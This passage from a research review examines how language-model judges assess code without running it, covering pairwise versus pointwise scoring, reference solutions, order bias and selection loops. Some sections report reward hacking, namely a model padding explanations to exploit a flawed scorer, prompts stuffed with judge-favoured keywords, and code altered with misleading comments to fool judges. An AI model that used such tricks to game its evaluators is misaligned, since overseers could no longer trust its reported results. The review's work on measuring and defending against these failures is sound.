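Training a reasoning model to judge didn't help either. RM-R1-32B was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and averaged about five points less than the original model's 67.7%. Practice at solving problems may be more useful. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B trained further on mathematics and then code, averaged 73.9%, compared with 64.7% for the original. The comparison with RM-R1 is less direct because the specialised judges used their own developers' prompts.

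The general-purpose judges all had the same prompt, with an instruction to write their own answer to the problem before comparing the two responses. This resembles commit-first judging, in which the judge fixes its answer before it looks at the candidate. Judges such as Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore also did some reasoning before the verdict, but they still scored close to chance. The reasoning models differed from them in their long chain of thought and the training that produced it.

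The prompt also makes it hard to tell how reasoning helped. Reasoning models are better at solving contest problems, so they probably had better answers to compare the candidates with, but they may have been no better at reading someone else's code. The two groups of judges also differ in age and training, so an experiment to isolate the effect of reasoning would have to vary it within one model.

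### Hard pairs and doubtful labels

Even the best judges had trouble with some pairs. On the hard part of the code-generation task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2%, Qwen3-8B 47.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.9%. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the top judges got a pair right, so the scores below 50% are partly a result of how they sorted the pairs.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, whose separate tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. A "good" response in CodeJudgeBench can therefore be faulty, which leaves the judge to choose between two broken programs. If a fifth of the "good" responses were faulty and an otherwise perfect judge guessed on those pairs, it would score 90%.

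### Effects of order and authorship

Swapping the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct program came first, and better on repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

The averages in the table don't show this effect. A judge that scores 74% when the correct program is second and 60% when it is first averages 67%, but for at least 14% of the pairs it must have chosen the second program in both orders.

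This matters more when a correct program has to win several comparisons. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took five attempts at each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred the correct program to every failing one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B scored almost the same on single pairs (72.9% and 72.4%). But on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 37% of cases and AceReason in 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to AceReason's sensitivity to order.

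Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code. Averaged over 12 judges that saw the complete responses, it was 79% for programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's pairs come from problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a stronger model's pairs come from harder problems. The low accuracy on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs may therefore reflect harder problems rather than the subtler mistakes that Li's results with coding agents suggest stronger models make.

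To allow for this, Jiang and colleagues compared the judges with one another on code written by the same model. The judges' rankings still varied with which model wrote the code. QwQ-32B was relatively better at judging Claude's programs, and RM-R1-32B at judging Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers suspect that coding style or formatting influences the verdicts.

The same 12 judges averaged 69.3% accuracy without comments, 70.3% with them, and 71.4% when they also saw the text around the code. Removing comments would protect a judge from the "correct code" comment that misled GPT-4o in the experiment by Moon and colleagues, and it lowered average accuracy here by only about one point. All the judges in the ACL version, including the reasoning models, were sensitive to changes such as reordered responses, renamed variables and misleading comments.

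### Choosing between two programs and approving one

A developer checking whether a program works usually has only that program, and the judge may do worse without a second one to compare it with. For the code-generation pairs, Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models score each program alone from 1 to 5, then checked whether the correct program in each pair got the higher score. The table shows percentages for five of the ten judges. The second-to-last column counts half of the ties as correct, as if they had been broken at random.

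| Judge | Correct program higher | Failing program higher | Tie | Pointwise, ties split | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

About half of the pairs ended in a tie. When QwQ-32B gave different scores, it scored the correct program higher 86% of the time. Ties explain much of the gap between pointwise scoring and pairwise judging, but even with ties broken at random, pointwise scoring trailed for all ten models, by between 3 and 22 points.

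Comparing two functions is easier than judging one alone. Suppose two functions are meant to return the largest number in a list. Both go through the list and keep the largest number so far, but one starts with the first number in the list and the other starts with 0. The second wrongly returns 0 for a list such as −3, −1. When a judge sees both functions, the fault is easy to find because they differ only in their starting value. When a judge sees only the faulty function, it could easily approve it, because the code looks complete and works on every list that contains a positive number.

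*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of models approving their own failing programs. For one contest problem, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs, of which 4 were correct. When it scored them one at a time from 1 to 10, it gave 12 of them full marks. At least 8 of the 12 incorrect programs therefore got full marks, an approval rate of at least two thirds if full marks count as approval. The program it selected passed the examples in the problem statement but was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the programs in pairs, it chose a correct one that used a faster method.

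On another problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. When the programs were scored individually, it got 8 out of 10 and a failing program got 10. The correct program came first in the pairwise ranking. Singh and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

Pairwise judging also did better in their overall results, where both methods used the same 1-to-10 scale. On problems from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest tasks, the program that GPT-OSS-20B selected was correct 66.1% of the time with pointwise scores and 73.3% with pairwise comparisons. For the Qwen3 model, the figures were 39.4% and 46.1%. Comparisons can require more calls to the model, but they still did better when both methods used the same number of calls. With 64 calls, the Qwen3 model averaged about 33% with pointwise scores and 45% with comparisons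 across the coding benchmarks.

The gain was smaller in absolute terms on real projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue for 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, then selected one for each issue without running any of them. Taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, selecting by pointwise score solved 28.3%, and selecting by comparison solved 33.3%.

Singh and colleagues explain the weakness of pointwise scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two competitors. Each program has a hidden quality *u*, and the chance that the judge prefers program A to program B is:

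P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If program A's quality is 2 and program B's is 1, the judge prefers A 73% of the time. The rate is the same if their qualities are −1 and −2, because only the difference matters. Comparisons can therefore rank programs without showing where they lie on the scale, which determines whether they should be approved. If the pass mark is 0, both programs deserve approval in the first case and neither does in the second.

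CodeJudgeBench's pairwise accuracy can't be turned into a false approval rate, because a judge could pick the correct program in every pair, score 100%, and still approve every failing program it sees alone. The pairwise prompt also reveals that one response is better, which is information a judge reviewing a single program doesn't have. If both programs fail, the judge must still choose one. The pointwise experiment comes closer to measuring false approval, but its table of ties doesn't separate pairs where both programs scored 5, meaning the failing one was falsely approved, from pairs where both scored 1.

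### Writing tests for harder problems

A judge can also write tests before giving its verdict and have a computer run the program on them. It then predicts the correct output for each input instead of predicting the verdict. This is no longer judging without execution, and the verdict is only as reliable as the tests.

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, compares direct predictions of correctness with tests written by a model. Both methods performed poorly on harder problems, but combining them worked consistently better than using either one alone. Tests were more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote them independently.

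The effect on false approvals depends on how the two signals are combined. If a program needs both the judge's approval and a clean run on the tests, adding the tests can only reduce false approvals and increase false rejections. If either signal is enough, adding the tests can only increase false approvals and reduce false rejections. Overall accuracy can rise in either case.

On the easier problems in *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), capable models using only ten generated tests per problem identified the best of several solutions with 79.1% and 71.4% accuracy on the two main benchmarks. More tests improved the results. Contest problems are harder to write tests for because the model has to work out the right output without a solution it can trust. In CodeJudgeBench, choosing the correct test case was the hardest of the three tasks for most judges, including reasoning models.

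### Training judges to reason at greater length

In *Aletheia* (January 2026), Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and varied how much the judges reasoned. Each judge saw a contest problem with two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test, and had to identify that program without running any code.

The judges were trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 lists of candidate programs. A judge wrote 16 answers for each list, and each answer received a reward of 1 for naming the correct program, 0 for naming a wrong one and −1 for being unreadable. One group of judges started from ordinary models that write a short chain of thought. The others started from reasoning models, with reasoning limited to about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens during training.

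The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of new problems, in percent. Guessing would score 32.1%.

| Reasoning during training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain of thought | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Long, up to 4,000 tokens | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Long, up to 8,000 tokens | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Long, up to 16,000 tokens | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, switching from short to long reasoning made little difference with the token limit kept at about 4,000, but at 14 billion it added more than 8 points. Raising the limit helped at every size, though the smallest model gained only 1.8 points from the last doubling, compared with 8.3 and 11.6 for the larger two. The effect of the limit is better evidence because those judges started from the same reasoning model, whereas the switch from short to long reasoning also changed the starting model.

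Reasoning was particularly useful when the wrong programs were nearly right, which are also the hardest for a developer to reject by eye. On lists where every wrong program passed 70% to 90% of its tests, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 44% with a short chain of thought, 55% with up to 4,000 tokens of long reasoning and 67% with up to 16,000.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also altered programs to mislead the judge, making the wrong ones look better and the correct one look worse. A little reasoning didn't always protect the judge. The 7-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 58% on the unaltered lists to 52% on the altered ones with a short chain of thought, and from 60% to 44% with up to 4,000 tokens of long reasoning. The largest judge, with the highest token limit, lost only about 4 points and still scored 84%.

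For the largest model, a training step cost about $37 with the highest reasoning limit, compared with $9.50 with a short chain of thought. Sampling several verdicts and taking the most common one helped judges with long reasoning modestly and those without it hardly at all, so it could not replace the longer training.

Each list contained exactly one correct program, so the judges never had the option of rejecting every program. *Aletheia* shows that longer reasoning makes a large enough judge better at finding the correct program when there is one. A judge trained this way would still pick a program from a list in which all the programs fail, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would reject any of them if it saw them one at a time.

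The Django patches that Shen and colleagues used provide more direct evidence about false approval, because the Claude models reviewed each patch on its own and could reject it. When the effort setting went from low to high, the models' false approval rates fell by 16 to 27 points, to about half. Higher effort allows more reasoning, but it also gives the model more opportunity to run the code and write tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

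## Whether a reference solution reduces false approval

Researchers can also help a judge by showing it a reference solution to compare with the program. On most code benchmarks, the same judge agreed more closely with the test results when it had a reference. That improvement could come from fewer false approvals, fewer false rejections or both, and only one of these experiments, from January 2025, gives enough figures to calculate false approval rates. Its judge's rate was 39% when it saw a human's solution and 91% when it saw only a description of the problem.

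### What a reference adds and how it can mislead

One task in *CodeJudge* is to sort the letters of each word in a sentence alphabetically without moving the words or spaces. The reference solution splits the sentence at every space, sorts the letters in each piece and rejoins the pieces. It shows the judge how to interpret the specification, including how to handle two spaces in a row. The judge can also trace the same input through the reference and the code being judged, then compare the results.

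A reference solution could help with all three of the main causes of false approval that Crupi and colleagues found. A judge that has missed a bug, such as a missing null check, may notice it after seeing the check in the reference. The reference can also show how a function uses the rest of the project and which interpretation of a vague description the tests require.

But a correct program doesn't have to resemble the reference. Another solution to the same task reads the sentence one letter at a time and builds each word as it goes. A judge that looks for similarity could reject that solution, and it could approve a near-copy of the reference that crashes because it sorts the letters without joining them back into a word.

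Tong and Zhang show this with the ratings from ICE-Score, an earlier judge with a scale of 0 to 4:

| Program | Rating without reference | Rating with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct near-copy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Correct, letter by letter | 3 | 3 |
| Broken near-copy | 2 | 3 |
| Empty function | 2 | 0 |

With the reference solution, the judge caught the empty function but raised its rating of the broken near-copy to match that of the correct letter-by-letter program. The researchers chose this single example, so it shows only that such an error can happen.

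The reference may also be wrong. Suppose it replaces two consecutive spaces with one. A judge that relies on it could reject a correct program for keeping both spaces and approve a program that makes the same mistake.

### ICE-Score

In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate programs from 0, for code that fails all possible tests, to 4, for code that passes them all. Zhuo prompted the judge to identify the problem's requirements, compare the code with them and assess the logic line by line. An early OpenAI code model wrote the programs as solutions to HumanEval problems in four languages, with about 20 per problem.

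Zhuo used Kendall's tau to measure how well the ratings agreed with the test results. Tau is 0 when the two are unrelated, and it rises as passing programs more consistently get higher ratings than failing ones. He calculated it within each problem and averaged the values, and he also calculated it across all the programs pooled. Each table cell shows tau without a reference, then with one.

| Language | Within each problem | All programs pooled |
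|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.427 → 0.388 | 0.330 → 0.412 |
| C++ | 0.320 → 0.274 | 0.313 → 0.367 |
| Python | 0.279 → 0.318 | 0.294 → 0.425 |
| JavaScript | 0.316 → 0.340 | 0.315 → 0.432 |
| Average | 0.336 → 0.330 | 0.313 → 0.409 |

The reference made no difference on average when the judge compared attempts at the same problem, but it helped in every language when programs were pooled across problems. Perhaps it made the ratings more consistent, so that a 3 on an easy problem meant much the same as a 3 on a hard one. That would be useful for approving programs one at a time, since a developer has to apply the same pass mark to all of them.

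The comparison is flawed because the judge may have been told to use a reference solution even when it wasn't given one. The published rating criteria tell the judge to compare the code with "the reference code", and Zhuo mentions changing only the list of evaluation steps when he supplied a reference.

Zhuo also compared the ratings with those of experienced developers, who had scored answers to short Python tasks from CoNaLa, a dataset based on the question site Stack Overflow. Here the reference had almost no effect on tau within each problem, which was 0.556 without it and 0.554 with it. When the judge had to reason step by step, tau was slightly higher with the reference (0.571) than without it (0.561).

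These results are all correlations. Zhuo didn't set a pass mark for turning the ratings into approvals, so the results don't give a false approval rate for ICE-Score.

### CodeJudge

*CodeJudge* splits the judging into two prompts. The first tells the model to identify what the task requires, analyse the program's logic and report any unmet requirements. This prompt can include a reference solution. The second prompt shows the model only the resulting analysis and asks for a "Yes" or a "No".

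Tong and Zhang compared this method with ICE-Score and a simple yes-or-no prompt. They used HumanEval problems in five languages, 100 competition-level problems from APPS, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks that require functions from many libraries. For ICE-Score, they counted only a rating of 4 as approval. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, first without a reference and then with one.

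| Method | HumanEval | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 65.2 → 76.0 | 40.3 → 52.7 | 41.7 → 65.8 |
| ICE-Score | 62.5 → 70.9 | 52.0 → 60.0 | 46.5 → 66.9 |
| CodeJudge | 73.1 → 80.6 | 57.0 → 68.3 | 54.6 → 74.6 |

The reference raised accuracy in all nine cases, by 7 to 24 points, and the gains were largest on BigCodeBench. With three other judges, however, the simple prompt gave different results. These are averages over the five languages of HumanEval:

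| Judge | Simple prompt | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.2 → 76.0 | 73.1 → 80.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 62.9 → 62.2 | 71.5 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 → 55.1 | 69.3 → 72.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.4 → 77.7 | 81.7 → 83.6 |

The reference helped all four models with the two-step method, but with the simple prompt it helped only GPT-3.5 and made Llama 3 8B worse. A judge may need to write out an analysis before it can use a reference, which would also fit Zhuo's result with step-by-step reasoning.

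The strongest judge, Llama 3 70B, gained only 2 points from the reference with the two-step method. Its gain on APPS is unclear because the paper gives two different values for its correlation without a reference. The main text gives 0.153, which is also GPT-3.5's value, while the appendix gives 0.359. The correlation with a reference is 0.391, so the gain could be 0.238 or 0.032.

Asking the judge to reason more sometimes made it less accurate. In a separate comparison of prompts, Tong and Zhang added a step-by-step instruction to the two-step prompt, and GPT-3.5's accuracy with a reference fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. In an example they give of such reasoning going wrong, the judge had a reference and a function with no code in it. It correctly noted that the function was incomplete, but then wrote a full solution of its own and concluded that "this code snippet" met the requirements and was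 consistent with the reference. That conclusion was about the judge's own code, but it would count as an approval of the empty function. The standard CodeJudge prompt forbids the judge from writing a corrected version.

On CoNaLa, where agreement is measured against developers' ratings instead of tests, including the reference lowered agreement for every combination of the four judges and three methods. With GPT-3.5, CodeJudge's tau fell from 0.538 to 0.457 and ICE-Score's from 0.462 to 0.253. Tong and Zhang suspect that the judges gave too much weight to differences from the reference. Zhuo had found almost no change on the same dataset, so the effect may depend on the version of GPT-3.5 or details of the prompt.

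CodeJudge makes yes-or-no decisions, but the paper gives only accuracies and correlations. These can't be converted into a false approval rate without knowing how many programs passed, and even that may not be enough. For example, in a set with equal numbers of passing and failing programs, a judge has an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.61 whether it approves 90% of the passing programs and 30% of the failing ones, or 70% of the passing programs and 10% of the failing ones. CodeJudge's averages on HumanEval with a reference are almost exactly these.

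The APPS result suggests more strongly that a reference reduces false approvals. With the reference, CodeJudge's wrong verdicts fell from 43% of all programs to about 32%. If fewer than 11% of the programs passed their tests, a decline in false rejections couldn't explain the whole drop, so false approvals must have fallen. Such a low pass rate is plausible for competition-level problems, but the paper doesn't report it.

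### A human's patch or the project's tests

In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, as their main judge, which they call a critic. It assessed patches that a coding agent, Factory Code Droid, had written for the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, which come from real GitHub projects. For each issue, the benchmark also includes a human developer's patch and the tests that came with that patch.

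The researchers gave the critic different kinds of reference. In one version, it saw the human's patch and judged whether the agent's patch would have the same effect. In another, it saw all the new tests at once and predicted whether the agent's patch would pass them all. In the version the researchers recommend, it saw one test at a time and predicted a pass or a fail for each. The patch then counted as approved only if the critic predicted a pass on every test. For comparison, the critic also judged patches from the text of the issue, with or without the hints the benchmark supplies.

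The paper gives precision, which is the share of approved patches that pass, and recall, the share of passing patches that the critic approves. The false approval rate follows from these and the share of all patches that pass:

false approval rate = passing share × recall × (1 / precision − 1) / (1 − passing share)

A text-similarity baseline approved every patch and was right 31.3% of the time, so 31.3% of the patches passed their tests. When the critic saw the human-written patch, its recall was 76.6% and its precision 47.1%, which means it approved about 39% of the patches that failed.

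The researchers presented the agent's patch in two ways in most conditions. The table gives the results for the more accurate presentation in each condition, in percent, with Youden's index in the last column.

| What the critic saw | Accuracy | Passing patches approved | Failing patches approved | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 35.3 | 94 | 91 | 3 |
| Issue text and hints | 44.7 | 84 | 73 | 11 |
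| Human's patch | 65.7 | 77 | 39 | 37 |
| All tests together | 44.3 | 86 | 75 | 12 |
| One test at a time | 71.4 | 95 | 82 | 14 |

With only the issue text, the critic approved nearly everything. Showing it the human's patch cut false approvals by more than half but raised false rejections from about 6% to 23%. Its Youden's index rose from 3 to 37, which means it became better at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code, not just stricter. The patch may help in the same way as pairwise judging, where the difference between two programs draws attention to the fault.

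Yadavally and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that tests are a better reference than a human's patch. They rely on F1, which was 82.1% for one test at a time, 58.3% for the human's patch and 47.6% for the issue text. But the precision, recall and accuracy for one test at a time are consistent only if about 69% of the patches passed, compared with 31% in the other conditions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 69% passed, approving every patch would give an F1 of about 82%, the same as the critic's score with one test at a time. If 31.3% passed, approving every patch would give 47.7%, which matches the critic's score with the issue text. Most of the apparent advantage of tests therefore comes from the change in the pass rate.

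The same problem affects accuracy. At 71.4%, the critic did better than random guesses weighted by how often tests pass, which scored 62.7%, but only slightly better than the 69% it would have scored by approving everything. (The paper's abstract says that the critic predicted the outcome for 84.8% of the patches, but this is its accuracy on single tests.)

The results on single tests confirm that the critic rarely detected failures. It detected only 8.3% of the failing tests. About 85% of all the tests passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been about as accurate as the critic. The researchers then counted a prediction as "fail" if the critic's stated confidence was 65% or lower and the test was long, which raised the share of failing tests detected to 10.3%.

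The critic's errors on individual tests can lead it to approve failing patches. Suppose a patch fails one of its ten tests, and the critic's errors on different tests are independent. The critic approves the patch if it misses the failing test, which happens 90% of the time, and correctly predicts the other nine. It predicts a passing test correctly 98.8% of the time, so it gets all nine right about 90% of the time. The chance of approval is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or about 81%. A patch that passes all ten tests has an 89% chance of approval, so approval is very weak evidence that a patch passes its tests. The critic would be less likely to approve a patch that failed several tests.

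Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though newer, did no better than Claude 3 Opus with one test at a time (F1 of 81.5% versus 81.8%). To predict a test's result, a model must follow a specific input through the code, and models have become better at this since 2024. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well current judges would use tests as a reference.

### References outside code

The more recent *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) examined open-ended responses in three languages. Kranti and Vajjala first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Because the responses were not programs, the study doesn't show how much a reference would reduce false approvals of code.

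*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), another study of question answering, reports that judges with a reference wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. When Yadavally and colleagues gave judges the human's patch, false approvals similarly fell and false rejections rose, though false approvals remained common.

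How much a reference helps seems to depend on how many different answers are acceptable. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, but the task was favourable because a correct answer simply repeated the reference. On 310 summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, the reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods.

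Code has features of both tasks. Many different programs can be correct, but a given input often has only one correct output. A judge that compares the text of a program with the reference is therefore more likely to go wrong than one that compares what the two programs do.

The closest recent work on programming is *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), in which Gemini 3 Pro judged whether model-written plans for solving contest problems were correct. It had a trusted explanation of each solution for comparison, and its judgments agreed strongly with an expert's. But the judge always had the explanation, so the result doesn't show how much the explanation helped. The judge also assessed plans rather than code, and a correct plan can still lead to a faulty program.

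A judge can also write its own reference solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps the judge catch wrong answers when its reference is right, but leads it to penalise correct answers when its reference is wrong.

### Wrong references

No published experiment appears to have given judges of code deliberately wrong reference solutions. The closest is *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), in which models marked students' physics answers after receiving no reference solution, a correct one or a wrong one. For one group of answers, the average marking error was about 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or a correct one, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with a wrong one. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the wrong solution.

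The models still ranked the answers fairly well when given a false solution. Claude's marks had a correlation of 0.885 with the human ranking when it was given a correct solution and 0.719 when it was given a false one. The false solution mainly shifted the marks, which would matter a lot for a judge that approves or rejects programs at a fixed pass mark.

These errors are equivalent to false rejections. For false approval, the more dangerous case is a program with the same fault as its reference. This could easily happen if the same model wrote both, or if their authors misread an ambiguous description in the same way. An experiment could measure the danger by showing a judge the same faulty program with a correct reference, a reference with a different fault, and a reference with the same fault.

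## What happens when programs are selected by a judge's score

Most of the false approval rates so far come from fixed sets of programs, which researchers collected before asking a judge to evaluate them. Developers also use judges in a loop, where a model writes many programs, a judge scores them, and the highest-scoring ones are kept or used as the starting point for more. The false approval rate among the programs selected this way can be much higher than the rate measured on a fixed set.

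### Why selection increases false approval

A judge is more likely to approve at least one broken program when it scores more attempts, even if its error rate stays the same. The hypothetical judge from earlier approves 20% of failing programs. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a problem it can't solve, and the judge's errors on them are independent. The chance that the judge rejects all 16 is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so about 97% of the time it approves at least one broken program.

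Generating programs until the judge approves one has a similar problem. If only 5% of a model's attempts pass the tests, the first program this judge approves has an 81% chance of failing them, and allowing more attempts doesn't lower that figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this with weak test suites in place of a judge. They accepted any program that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then ran the accepted programs on larger suites. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, even unlimited attempts by a weaker model could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by a stronger one.

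A real judge may miss the same kind of fault every time, so its errors are not independent. Suppose 20 of 100 failing programs share a fault that the judge always misses, and it catches every other fault. Its false approval rate is 20%. If the loop keeps the approved programs and generates variations on them, most of the later failures will contain the missed fault, and the rate will approach 100% even though the judge hasn't changed. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this risk in evolutionary program search, where one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones.

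The loop can also find features that a judge scores highly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser rewrote a prompt to improve a judge's scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation begin with a stock passage full of them. The passage raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured the effect of selection on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself. The approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate for a program picked at random, and 59 points higher for the program the judge selected from all 16. Selection raised the pass rate only from 27% to 29%. These figures imply that the judge approved at least 82% of the failing programs it selected, compared with 45% of failing programs in the fixed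 set.

Selection by a judge can still improve results, as it did for the GitHub patches in the study by Singh and colleagues. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), selecting the best of 4 answers to open-ended questions raised the average score by 7.8 points, and selecting the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. However, another language model assigned those scores and may have shared some of the judges' preferences.

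Whether selection helps depends on how well the judge ranks attempts at the same task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program could determine exactly which reasons were relevant. One flawed scoring method didn't penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model learned to add them to its explanations. Its score under that method ended at 0.94, while the true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against a language-model judge did no harm, which the researchers attribute to the judge still ranking explanations mostly correctly despite its errors.

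A judge's scores can agree well with reference scores overall and still rank responses to the same prompt poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 scored four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Selecting the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

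### A selection loop with a standard judge

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (September 2026), Gozel tested a selection loop on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using G-Eval, a scoring method in the evaluation framework DeepEval. Gozel followed DeepEval's documentation and chose the stronger option wherever it offered a choice.

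Each run had 12 rounds:

1. Sonnet wrote eight programs.
2. Each program received a score from 0 to 1. Half came from its pass rate on a visible test suite and half from the judge.
3. The loop kept the two best programs and used them as the starting point for the next eight.

This produced 96 programs per run. Held-out tests measured whether each program was correct, but the loop never received the results. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 and failed the held-out tests. A program that passes every visible test already has a score of 0.5, so it reaches 0.8 if the judge gives it at least 0.6.

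On an interval-merging task, 90 of the 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second were high-scoring failures. At least 94% of the failing programs in the first run and 97% in the second therefore got a high score. All the programs passed every visible test. In the final round, the average scores in the two runs were 0.97 and 0.96, but the programs passed only two thirds of the held-out checks.

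### The fault that the judge praised

The task was to combine intervals that overlap or touch. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 3) share the endpoint 2, so they become (1, 3). The intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate because there is a gap between 2 and 3.

The winning program used this condition to decide whether to merge the next interval with the previous one:

`current_start <= last_end + 1`

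With (1, 2) and (3, 4), the previous interval ends at 2 and the next starts at 3. The condition becomes 3 ≤ 3, which is true, so the program returns (1, 4). Without the "+ 1", the condition would be 3 ≤ 2, which is false, and the intervals would stay separate.

The judge gave this program full marks, with the explanation that the condition "correctly handles touching intervals" and that the specification required merging (1, 2) and (3, 4). This explanation describes the code's behavior accurately but gets the specification wrong. The condition would be right if the intervals were ranges of whole days, since day 3 comes straight after day 2, and the judge's score may reflect a similar interpretation.

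The visible tests couldn't correct the mistake. The only one with touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which the program merges correctly with or without the "+ 1". Both versions therefore scored the same on the tests, and only the judge's half of the score could rank one above the other.

The results were less severe on the other tasks. On duration parsing, which converts text into a length of time, 37 programs in one run and 41 in the other were high-scoring failures, but every program in the final round of both runs was correct. On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so the judge had no failures to approve.

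The experiment doesn't show how much selection contributed. The gap between score and correctness on interval merging was already present in the first round, before the loop had selected any programs. A run that kept programs at random would have shown how common the fault is without selection by score, but Gozel didn't include one. The results do show that the loop kept the fault for 12 rounds when its judge approved of it.

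Restricting the judge to all-or-nothing scores didn't solve the problem. In the one run with this setting, the final programs passed 83% of the held-out checks, but their judge score was a perfect 1.0.

### Commit-first judging

A judge that reads a candidate program first may adopt the program's interpretation of the task. Commit-first judging aims to prevent this by having the judge write and commit to its own solution before comparing the candidate with it. The judge accepts the candidate only if the two match. The candidate can be visible from the start, as long as the judge doesn't use it before committing.

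The idea comes from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), and the main evidence for it is on school mathematics problems. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to write answers that it would approve, then had the original model judge the wrong ones. The judge still approved 72% of them when the prompt told it to solve the problem before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison.

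The answer to each of these problems is a single number, so a match is easy to check. The method was less effective in Zhou's test on code. When Qwen3-8B chose among the 16 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, the method reduced the gap between the approval rate and the pass rate from 38 points to 23. A 14-billion-parameter judge had almost the same gap with the method. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

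Gozel repeated the runs with a commit-first judge, which solved each task once before the loop began. The table shows the number of high-scoring failures in each run of 96 programs, and the last column shows the share of held-out checks that the final programs passed.

| Task | Judge | High-scoring failures | Final checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | Standard | 90 and 93 | 67% in both runs |
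| Interval merging | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Standard | 37 and 41 | 100% in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one run, 67% in the other |

On interval merging, the judge's recorded solution passed all the held-out checks. A program with the extra "+ 1" gives the wrong result on (1, 2) and (3, 4), so it doesn't match that solution. No failing program still received a high score.

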